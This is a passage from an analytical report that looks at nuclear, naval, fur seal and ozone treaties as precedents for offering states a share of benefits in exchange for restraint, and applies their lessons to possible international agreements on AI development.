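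Earlier benefits might have helped more than larger ones. The authority could have built one of its first production plants on Soviet territory, giving the Soviets something to seize if the United States backed out. But they could also have seized the plant even if the United States had not backed out, and by Baruch's estimate they might then have had a bomb within a year.

In December 1945, Byrnes had taken a looser American plan to Moscow that allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one had finished. This could have reduced the imbalance, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better staging alone would have been enough. Every sequence favours one side at some point, and the two sides also disagreed about how much each step was worth.

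### Why the benefits brought inspectors with them

The Soviet government had two reasons to fear inspectors. Foreigners travelling freely through the country might weaken its hold on power, and any map of its atomic sites would also be a list of targets. The second fear was reasonable, since several American generals, including Henry Arnold and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

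Barnard and colleagues had tried to make inspection less burdensome. They expected the authority's engineers to learn most of what they needed by running plants and advising the operators of licensed reactors. They thought this would work better than sending in police, and it probably would have. But for Stalin, it meant the benefits would come with foreign staff. A larger share of atomic power would have brought more licensed reactors, and so more foreigners with a right to enter them.

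Washington could have avoided this problem by offering food, machinery or reconstruction loans, which the Soviet Union badly needed after the war. Such aid would have made the bargain more attractive but not made inspection safer for the Soviet state. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten that state's survival.

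### Was the veto worth fighting over?

Baruch made the veto a central issue, but Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought he was wasting his effort. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, and a vote in the Security Council would not stop them. Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise.

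The argument is convincing about the punishment of a major breach but weaker about the authority's ordinary work, which would have included deciding which reactors were dangerous, where to build plants and how much fuel each country could have. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice. A veto over these routine decisions would have protected Moscow from being outvoted.

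More reactors would not have solved this problem, because a hostile majority could have withheld the fuel. Moscow needed a secure role in decisions, which is harder for a leading state to give than money. Baruch could still have kept the ban on vetoing punishment while requiring Soviet consent for some decisions about plants and licences. There is little reason to think this alone would have saved the plan, but it would have been a smaller concession for the United States than giving up its bombs early.

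### Had Stalin already decided?

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have rejected any American plan that enforced a halt.

The cost of the Soviet bomb programme suggests how large a payment would have had to be. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the programme cost more than the American project, which came to about $1.9 billion. They also cite a calculation that Soviet output in 1946 was roughly 14 times that amount. On these figures, Stalin was willing to spend the equivalent of at least 7% of a year's output on the bomb, even though the war had devastated the country.

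The United States could have afforded to match that sum, since it later spent about $13 billion on the Marshall Plan. But the amount a state spends on a weapon is only the minimum it thinks the weapon is worth, and Stalin wanted the bomb partly to deprive Washington of the political advantages of a monopoly. Shared danger can reduce the payment needed to secure restraint, as in Gan's model, but only if governments believe the danger is real. Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race, and American officials were not very worried about one either, because most of them expected to stay ahead.

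The closest thing to direct evidence on whether a larger share would have won Soviet agreement comes from November 1948, when the two sides were discussing quotas for atomic production. These could have guaranteed each country a certain amount. A draft directive to Soviet delegates described quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. By then the Soviet Union was less than a year from its first bomb test, so the directive is weaker evidence of what Moscow would have accepted in 1946.

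Gromyko also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. That expectation may have partly shaped Stalin's decision, and he might have weighed an offer differently if he had believed it. Historians still know much less about Stalin's thinking than about Truman's.

### Did Washington mean it?

The Acheson-Lilienthal report seems to have been written in the belief that its plan could work. The US negotiators were less committed. Baruch and his associates regarded their proposal as the most their country could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. By mid-1946, the Truman administration had largely given up on international control and was continuing the talks for propaganda.

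Soviet officials had reason to be suspicious even if they knew none of this. Truman had cancelled lend-lease, the wartime programme of American supplies, and at least one historian thinks this hardened Soviet attitudes. Then the Atomic Energy Act stopped the United States from sharing atomic information even with Britain, an ally. The Act was consistent with Baruch's offer, because Congress could have lifted the ban once safeguards were working. But the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines first and then rely on a vote in Congress to receive what Baruch had promised.

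Promising more does little to persuade a recipient that doubts the promise will be kept. Suppose Soviet leaders saw a one-in-ten chance that the United States would deliver. A benefit worth 100 if delivered would then have been worth 10 to them, and doubling it would have added only another 10. Raising their confidence to five in ten would have made the original benefit worth 50. A halt in bomb production during the talks might have raised their confidence more than any additional benefit, but American planners would have objected. The United States had only 13 bombs by the end of 1947, and the planners were counting on them to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

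The veto is the weakest of the five explanations. Stalin's decision to build a bomb is the hardest for any offer to overcome, but it was connected to the order of the steps and his doubts about American intentions. To get its own officials to accept the plan, the United States had made giving up its bombs the last step. That gave Moscow a good reason to refuse, however generous the later benefits might have been.

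### An offer made after the milestone

The talks failed before there was an agreement, so they are evidence about the participation condition, mainly the laggard's. The United States never had to hand over its plants or destroy its last bombs, so nobody knows whether it would have complied. Many of its officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they might well have looked for reasons to delay the final steps.

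The timing also differed from that of a triggered agreement. Baruch made his offer after the United States had built the bomb, when everyone knew who was ahead. In 1944, before any country had tested a bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had suggested something closer to a triggered agreement. He urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling it. They didn't, so the episode can't show whether Stalin would have accepted limits before he knew that the United States had succeeded.

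A share of AI's benefits could be a much better offer than Baruch's, because AI already earns money around the world, whereas atomic power in 1946 was still a hope. But AI may also be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from building more. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau in AI, so a leading state has more reason to keep advancing and a lagging state has more reason to fear that it will.

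## Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful technology buy restraint?

Two decades after the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored a different nuclear bargain. By then both had large arsenals, Britain, France and China also had the bomb, and officials expected many more countries to follow. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them. The other members agree never to get them, and in return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and to assistance in using it.

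Nearly every country has joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons at some point, and nine have them today. The treaty is a large and long-lived attempt to have states give up a dangerous technology in return for a share of its benefits. That offer may not explain their restraint, because many of them might have done without the bomb anyway, and others had allies or threats to persuade them.

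### What the states agreed to

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and from helping other states make them. Article II bars the other members from making or acquiring such weapons, or seeking help in making them. Article III requires these members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body that checks that they are not diverting civilian material to bombs.

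The benefits come mainly from Article IV. It gives all members a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular attention to developing countries. Article V covers peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Non-nuclear states were to get these explosions cheaply, without paying for the research behind them. The technique proved dirty and uneconomic, and no state ever received the service. States that sign an AI agreement in return for a particular application also risk choosing one that turns out to be worthless.

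Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and no number of weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes Argentina's description of the whole arrangement as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the signing. Because that date had already passed, states could not qualify by rushing to test a device. India tested one in 1974 and has never gained the status. The Kyoto Protocol's baselines for refrigerant factories also used past dates to prevent a rush to qualify.

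### How the benefits reached their recipients

President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in 1953. Hymans (2011) traces both the IAEA's founding statute and the treaty's Article IV to that idea. The agency opened in 1957. According to Brown (2012), in *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'*, its purpose was to make states safer by giving them less reason to seek the bomb. It has promoted and policed nuclear technology ever since.

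Most of the technology moved directly between governments. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers mostly wanted to strengthen their allies, build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, help other democracies. He found very little evidence that they chose recipients in order to prevent proliferation. So most of this aid was not given directly in exchange for restraint, even if recipients later had to show restraint to keep it.

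The IAEA's technical cooperation programme sends experts, training and equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and electricity, but it is small. The United States is its largest contributor and gave more than $374 million beyond its regular dues between 2010 and 2018, according to a speech on the New Paradigms Forum. That is less than $50 million a year for a programme that serves well over a hundred countries. The programme may matter to a poor country's hospitals, but it can't explain why West Germany or Japan didn't build nuclear weapons. For states like those, the valuable benefit was commercial trade in reactors and fuel.

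Technical cooperation has sometimes worked like a side payment. Countries that disagree with Washington have tended to receive more of it after making concessions on nonproliferation, or while sitting on the IAEA's governing board. The board can also withdraw it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, when the board cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran, countries including Cuba, Indonesia and Syria complained that it was using the programme as a political tool. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to weapons. The complaint had some force because governments resent losing a right more than losing a reward, and Article IV calls peaceful use a right.

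For years, states could get nuclear technology without joining the treaty. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on India's assurance that it would use them peacefully. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. In 1978, the United States began requiring buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The group did not adopt the same rule until 1992, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017). Until then, a state could stay outside the treaty and still buy much of what members could buy, so Article IV's promise of peaceful technology gave states little extra reason to join.

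### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Much civilian nuclear technology also has military uses. Power reactors produce plutonium, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the used fuel. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium for bombs. Scientists who train on civilian projects can later work on weapons.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire the bomb. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

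Brown and Kaplow (2014) reached a similar conclusion about the IAEA's technical cooperation. Their result is awkward for the agency because, as Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) point out, this programme is one of its core activities. The result concerns aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, and not aid such as radiotherapy machines.

Both findings could partly reflect which states seek aid and which suppliers give it. A supplier may help a state because they share an enemy, and that enemy already gives the state a reason to want the bomb. A government considering a weapon also has more reason than others to ask for fuel-cycle training. Sweden launched its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s with the explicit aim of making plutonium for weapons as a by-product. In such cases, interest in weapons leads to the civilian programme, and statistical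 controls can account only for the motives that researchers can measure.

Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries that build power reactors are more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 and separately examined how 17 weapons programmes turned out. He also looked at how well American intelligence tracked weapons programmes and how often the United States imposed sanctions over them.

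| Measure | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the state faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

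The 0.51% represents only about four weapons programmes. Once Miller accounted for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had about 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could be due to chance. A strong industrial base raised the odds more than sevenfold. Seven of his nine statistical models, however, estimated slightly lower odds for countries with energy programmes, and none showed a clear effect in either direction.

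Only five countries started a nuclear energy programme before they sought weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a working power reactor before it sought weapons, and scholars still argue about whether it wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons.

The results are fragile because the numbers are so small. North Korea had a foreign-built power reactor under construction for about a year but never had an operating energy programme, and Miller counts it as having none. If it is counted as having one, the success rates become 5 of 10 with an energy programme and 2 of 7 without. Countries that can afford power reactors also differ from the rest in ways his controls may not account for.

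Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They could gain training and knowledge without depending on foreign fuel. A country with working reactors has gained the same knowledge, but it also risks losing the foreign fuel it depends on. Hymans goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons.

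### Fuel that suppliers could cut off

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium in precisely made fuel rods. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel for the most common kind of reactor. The rest had to import it or alarm other governments by building their own enrichment plants. Nearly all the fuel makers belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

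Sweden shows how this dependence could grow. Using its early reactors for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States, which had supplied their heavy water. By 1963, Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. The fuel would come from the United States, with American inspections attached. Washington kept the fuel's price low partly to encourage this choice, in effect subsidizing a technology that made a bomb harder to build. Sweden had other reasons to give up its weapons plans, but the subsidy removed the easiest route to plutonium.

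Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over the island's nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat from Washington, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless Seoul dropped its plan for a reprocessing plant. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

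Miller acknowledges that these are favourable cases, because the United States was an ally or friend of all three. It also threatened to withdraw military protection and foreign aid from Taiwan and South Korea, so nobody can say how much the fuel contributed on its own.

The threat of sanctions failed elsewhere for reasons that would apply to any payment. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when it put other interests first. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the objection to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Hal Brands quotes him in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews by historians and political scientists. South Africa faced sanctions over both apartheid and its nuclear programme. Its leaders expected the sanctions to continue even if they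 stopped work on the bomb, so they had little to gain by stopping.

Accepting the technology also made weapons work harder to hide. Foreign suppliers visited the sites, inspectors came regularly, and spies knew which buildings and scientists to watch. The figures on underestimates in Miller's table come from 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries, and declassified assessments may not be typical. The agencies were not much more accurate about countries with energy programmes. They overestimated these countries' weapons work 48.1% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the others. False alarms like these could endanger a pause in AI development, because a state that wrongly believes its rival is cheating may restart its own programme.

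A determined cheater could refuse the benefits, so benefits that come with inspections tend to attract the states that least need inspecting. Israel and North Korea built their main weapons facilities without an energy programme. Iraq, an NPT member, pursued enrichment secretly in the 1980s and was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme. American analysts had missed much of it, partly because they assumed that Iraq would need a foreign power reactor first.

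A leading AI state could cut off monitored access to a model, just as suppliers could cut off reactor fuel. Chips and model weights, like scientific training, stay with the recipient. But a cut-off works only if the recipient has no good substitute. Sweden and Taiwan could not easily replace American fuel, but China already makes capable AI models of its own.

### Did joining the treaty change what states did?

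No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The record is impressive, though it leaves out near misses such as Iraq. It is also weak evidence that the treaty caused the restraint, because states that don't want the bomb are the most likely to sign.

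Comparing members with non-members can make the treaty look very effective even if it changes nothing. Suppose that ten of 100 states want nuclear weapons and that the treaty has no effect on any state. If 85 of the 90 uninterested states join but only three of the ten interested ones do, about 3% of members and 58% of non-members will seek the bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by accounting for how willing each state already was to make such commitments. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Other researchers disagree. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 quantitative studies with conflicting results, and whether statistics can settle the matter at all.

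Comparing members with non-members can also miss some of the restraint the treaty produces. A state outside the treaty may do without the bomb because its neighbours have joined.

Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, their result does not show that technology caused the restraint. According to CSIS, they think the treaty works partly by giving states better information about one another, which makes cheating riskier, and partly through domestic politics. Neither mechanism depends on supplying reactors. A treaty with inspections but without Article IV's promise of peaceful technology might have had much the same effect on the states that joined it, although fewer developing countries might have signed.

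### Protection and pressure from the superpowers

Many of the countries best able to build a bomb were American allies. Bleek and Lorber found in 2014 that a promise of nuclear protection reduces a state's incentive to develop its own weapons, which Gartzke and Kroenig say supports conventional wisdom. Such a promise addresses the fear that makes a state want the bomb, but cheap electricity does not. Brands asks whether what mattered most in places like West Germany and South Korea was the promise itself or the American troops stationed there.

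Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, give the superpowers an even larger role, arguing that nonproliferation could become widespread only because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to coerce the states that resisted. France's bomb had disrupted the American alliance, and China's had disrupted the Soviet one. Collusion let the superpowers share the burden of enforcement and kept each from taking advantage when the other pressured its clients. Coe and Vaynman support this with the record of the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

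Benefits could still have played a part under Coe and Vaynman's theory. Two superpowers might be able to coerce a handful of defiant states, but not dozens. Coe and Vaynman therefore think enforcement was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily under a broader bargain. Peaceful technology may have helped by keeping the number of holdouts small. Enforcement also made the bargain more attractive, since a government could give up the bomb with less fear that its neighbour would build one.

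The United States and the Soviet Union also blocked a route to the bomb by limiting what nuclear suppliers sold. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that suppliers compete for customers unless a cartel restrains them, and that this competition makes it easier for buyers to get dangerous technology. In the 1970s, Washington wholly or partly prevented sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured tighter safeguards on them. Gheorghe warns that the conditions for such action may be weakening.

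Some historians think this account overstates the role of collusion. In the same set of reviews, Leopoldo Nuti puts more weight on Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and on the rough nuclear balance between the superpowers, which pushed them to stabilise Europe. He also notes that both governments put broader Cold War strategy ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted. The superpowers did cooperate, but their cooperation depended on a common interest in stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

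Protection and pressure were probably the main reasons for restraint among the countries best able to build a bomb. Peaceful technology made membership easier to accept, and in a few cases Washington could effectively threaten to withhold fuel supplies. The evidence is too thin to say how many countries would have built weapons without Article IV.

### The leaders kept what they had

The treaty did not test whether a payment could keep a leading state in an agreement. It allowed the five nuclear-weapon states to keep and improve their arsenals, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. Those five states never faced a halt like the one in a triggered agreement, so the fact that they stayed in the treaty is not evidence that a leading state would accept one.

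The NPT is a better precedent for an arrangement in which the United States keeps developing AI while other countries hold back in return for access to its models, but even then it fits China poorly. The states that gave up nuclear weapons were mostly far behind the leaders or under their protection. The Soviet Union, the United States' nearest rival, was allowed to keep its nuclear weapons and gave up nothing it wanted to keep. China's position in AI is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1968 than to Sweden's, so it would have little reason to accept the terms Sweden did.

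*The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, describes a bargain in which the non-nuclear states gave the nuclear-weapon states legitimacy under international law in exchange for efforts to reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear arsenals. The nuclear-weapon states received that legitimacy as soon as the treaty took effect, but their duty to pursue disarmament had no deadline. American and Russian stockpiles have fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, mainly because the two countries negotiated cuts with each other and the Cold War ended.

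The treaty's members scheduled their latest five-yearly review for April and May 2026 in New York. The previous two conferences, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document, and the disarmament half of the bargain has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that Trump had declined Vladimir Putin's proposal to keep observing its central limits for another year. Trump said he wanted broader talks that included China, and threatened to resume nuclear testing. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, put the cost of the US nuclear modernisation programme at nearly $2 trillion and warned that the arms race was pushing other states towards arsenals of their own.

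The states without nuclear weapons can withhold little in response. They can't take back the recognition they gave the five nuclear powers. They can leave the treaty with three months' notice, but a state that left would risk losing its fuel supplies and alarming its neighbours, while the nuclear powers would keep their weapons.

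## When have payments kept capable states inside other treaties?

Some treaties have required more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required little of the leading nuclear states, and have offered something in return to states that could have profited by breaking them. Examples are a 1911 convention on fur seals, a 1922 treaty on battleships, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a 1994 deal on North Korea's plutonium programme. Only the battleship treaty restrained a state that could have pulled far ahead of its rivals.

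### What makes a treaty self-enforcing

No court can make a state keep its promises, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer staying to leaving. The economist Scott Barrett calls an agreement self-enforcing when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given how the other members would react. In a 1994 paper on environmental treaties, he showed that such agreements attract many members mainly when cooperation brings little benefit, because each state does better by letting the others do the work when the benefit is large.

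In an example with ten identical states, each state that restrains itself loses 5 but provides a benefit of 2 to every state, including itself. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets a net 15, but a state that quits while the other nine continue gets 18. An agreement among three states holds because each gets 1 and knows that if it left, the other two would lose by restraining themselves and would stop. In a larger agreement, states gain by leaving until only three remain.

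Payments among the ten can't fix this, because each state needs an extra 3 to stay and whatever one receives has to come from another. But if the members refused to trade with any state that left, and that state lost more than 3 as a result, all ten would stay. Payments are more useful when states differ, because those that gain most from cooperation can afford to pay those that gain least. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) applies this reasoning to the fur seal and ozone treaties.

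### Sealskins in exchange for staying ashore

In the late nineteenth century, Canadian and then Japanese ships hunted fur seals in the open North Pacific. They killed many females, and many of the seals they shot sank before the crews reached them. The seals bred on a few islands belonging to the United States, Russia and, from 1905, Japan. Sealers there could take young males, which a herd can easily spare because each successful bull mates with many females. Ending the hunt at sea would therefore leave more skins to share, but the Canadian and Japanese crews would lose their catch.

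The United States, Japan and Russia signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* in 1897. It also needed the support of Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign policy and would not approve it. All four countries signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* in 1911. It banned hunting at sea, except by indigenous hunters in canoes, and required the parties to share the skins taken on land.

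| Herd | Britain (for Canada) | Japan | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American islands | 15% | 15% | – | 70% |
| Russian islands | 15% | 15% | 70% | – |
| Japanese islands | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Any future herd on British islands | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The payments began before the herd had recovered. The United States advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the convention took effect, then kept part of the skins due to them until it had recovered the money. It also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins in any year when it allowed commercial killing. In a year with a kill of 5,000, the guarantee raised each country's share from 15% to 20%.

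Canada and Japan still had to worry that the owners would stop killing seals and owe them nothing. If the United States banned commercial killing, it had to pay Canada and Japan $10,000 each per year, which it could recover later in skins. It could suspend these payments if its herd fell below 100,000. Russia and Japan had to kill at least 5% of their seals each year in the last ten years of the 15-year term, unless their herds became too small.

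Breaches were fairly easy to see. The three owners patrolled the waters around their herds, and any member's navy could seize an offending ship on the high seas, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. Members also refused to import skins without an official mark from the herd's owner. London was the main market, so a hunter from a country outside the treaty would have struggled to sell his catch. Barrett stresses this ban because newcomers have more reason to hunt seals when a treaty makes them more plentiful.

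The herd recovered, helped by an American halt to commercial killing on land from 1912 to 1917. A 1912 census counted about 216,000 seals on the Pribilofs, the main American breeding islands. By the 1940s, rough estimates were well above a million. Because Canada and Japan received a percentage, their reward for not hunting at sea grew with the herd.

Japan gave notice in 1940, complaining that the seals ate too many fish, and left the following year. Its share of the skins did not benefit its fishing industry. After the war, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States revived the bargain in the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* (1957), which lasted until 1984.

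### Battleships and the Washington treaty

After the First World War, the United States was on course to have the world's strongest navy. Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916. Britain was deep in debt, and Japan was planning a large fleet despite having a much smaller economy. When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers. Fifteen were still under construction, and the United States had already spent more than $330 million on them.

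The resulting treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, with lower limits for France and Italy. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the ratio for the first three countries as 15:15:10, but these limits make it 15:15:9.

In return for Japan accepting the lower limit, the United States and Britain promised not to build up their Pacific island possessions into naval bases that could threaten it. The pledge covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong but not Hawaii or Singapore, and Japan accepted a similar freeze on several of its own islands. Without a strong base in the western Pacific, the American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan, so a Japanese fleet with 60% of the American tonnage was much stronger there than the ratio implied. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's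 telegrams and knew that it would accept 60% if it had to, provided it got a guarantee about Pacific fortifications. The telegrams are direct evidence that a concession helped a weaker state accept an unequal limit.

The concessions to the United States were mostly in other agreements from the same conference. On 10 December, the American delegate Henry Cabot Lodge presented a draft treaty to protect the rights of the United States, Britain, France and Japan in their Pacific islands, according to Directory and Chronicle's *Washington Conference Resolutions, 1921* (1922). The final version replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan that had worried American naval planners. A nine-country treaty promised equal access to trade in China, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025). Japan also agreed to return Shandong, a Chinese province where it had taken over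 German rights during the war, and Britain accepted an American navy as large as its own.

The naval treaty had no inspectors, but members had to tell one another when they began a replacement ship and how large it would be. A battleship also took about three years to build, in a yard that foreign attachés could watch. Some cheating went undetected for years, because understating a ship's weight was easier than hiding the ship. Competition also moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. The five powers' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, extended the pause in building replacement capital ships through 1936. Britain, Japan and the United States also agreed to limit their cruisers.

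Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed two years later. Many Japanese naval officers had never accepted the lower ratio, and they no longer thought the freeze on fortifications made it worthwhile. The US threat to start fortifying was also weak. In 1939, the House of Representatives refused even $5 million for harbour works on Guam.

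### Did the concessions restrain the United States, or did the cost?

If the concessions explain American restraint, the case is a precedent for using concessions to persuade a leading state to stop. The official record offers some support for this explanation. In February 1932, after Japan had seized Manchuria, Secretary of State Henry Stimson wrote in a public letter that the United States had given up its lead in battleships, and left Guam and the Philippines without new fortifications, partly because of the promises about China. He was trying to pressure Japan, so he had a reason to emphasise the connection. His letter implied a threat to abandon the naval limits, but the United States kept to them until they expired.

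The end of the alliance between Britain and Japan mattered more to American security. Under the treaty's limits, the two allies together would have had 840,000 tons of capital ships, 60% more than the United States. Separately, neither was allowed more than the United States. An American government that expected to face both navies could hardly have accepted the limits. But Britain gave up little by ending the alliance, since Canada opposed renewing it and Britain wanted good relations with the United States.

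The evidence for cost is stronger. In May 1921, six months before the conference, the Senate voted unanimously to ask the president to negotiate naval reductions with Britain and Japan. The House agreed the following month, with only four votes against. The country was in a recession, and the governing Republicans had promised lower taxes. Hughes then made his offer on the first day of the conference, before the other governments had agreed to any of the political terms. He knew those terms were on the agenda, and the Senate could still have rejected a treaty without them, but the desire to stop building warships clearly came first. In the treaty, the parties wrote that they wanted "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

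The Senate votes in March 1922 support the same conclusion. Senators approved the naval limits by 74 votes to 1. The Pacific treaty that ended the alliance, supposedly one of America's rewards, passed by only 67 to 27, four votes more than it needed. If senators had backed the limits in exchange for the political settlement, one would expect more of them to have voted for that treaty.

The best evidence that the bargain over battleships was not all that held the United States back is its record on cruisers. It could still build as many as it liked, but it did not begin another until October 1926, by which time Japan had begun at least eight. Annual spending on the navy had roughly halved, from about $650 million in fiscal 1921 to about $330 million in 1923. Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty strength until 1934.

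The United States therefore wanted to stop building mostly because of the cost, and the matching limits on Britain and Japan made stopping safe. A president who halted the programme alone would have risked letting a rival catch up. The political concessions played a smaller part, mainly by reducing the number of ships the United States thought it needed. The case is a weak precedent for paying a leading state to stop when it wants to continue.

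The naval case is better evidence that a leading state can be persuaded to stop if it already wants to and fears only that others won't. An American president might not face the same pressure at home to stop when an AI agreement is triggered. Halting the naval programme saved the government a great deal because Congress had to vote money for every battleship, whereas halting AI development would save it very little because private investors pay for most of it.

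The potential leader also stayed in the naval treaty for its whole term, while Japan, the weaker state, left. Japan's resentment of its 60% share fits the unequal-share variant of Gan's model, in which the laggard is more likely than the leader to break out.

### The ozone fund and the trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators. Rich countries made most of these chemicals, but China, India and others could have expanded production cheaply and undone much of the treaty's benefit. China and India stayed out of the treaty until its members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' added costs of complying. These countries also received an extra ten years to meet most of the early limits.

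By 22 May 2025, the Fund had taken in $5.06 billion and allocated $4.46 billion, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). Its income over more than three decades is less than 1% of what the four big American technology companies planned to invest in 2026, but a fund that small could make a difference because chemical substitutes were cheap.

The Fund pays for costs such as new equipment, patents and training. For factories that make the chemicals, it can also cover lost profits and compensation for displaced workers. In its current work on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of warming gases that members agreed in 2016 to reduce, it limits what it will pay for each kilogram a factory eliminates, with a standard ceiling of $13.76 for domestic refrigerator makers. A country gets the money in instalments and must report how it used each one before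 receiving the next.

Factories must also have existed by a cut-off date of 2020 or 2024, depending on the country. Companies therefore had more than three years after the 2016 deal to add capacity that might qualify for payment. Officials had made a similar mistake with the HFC-23 credits.

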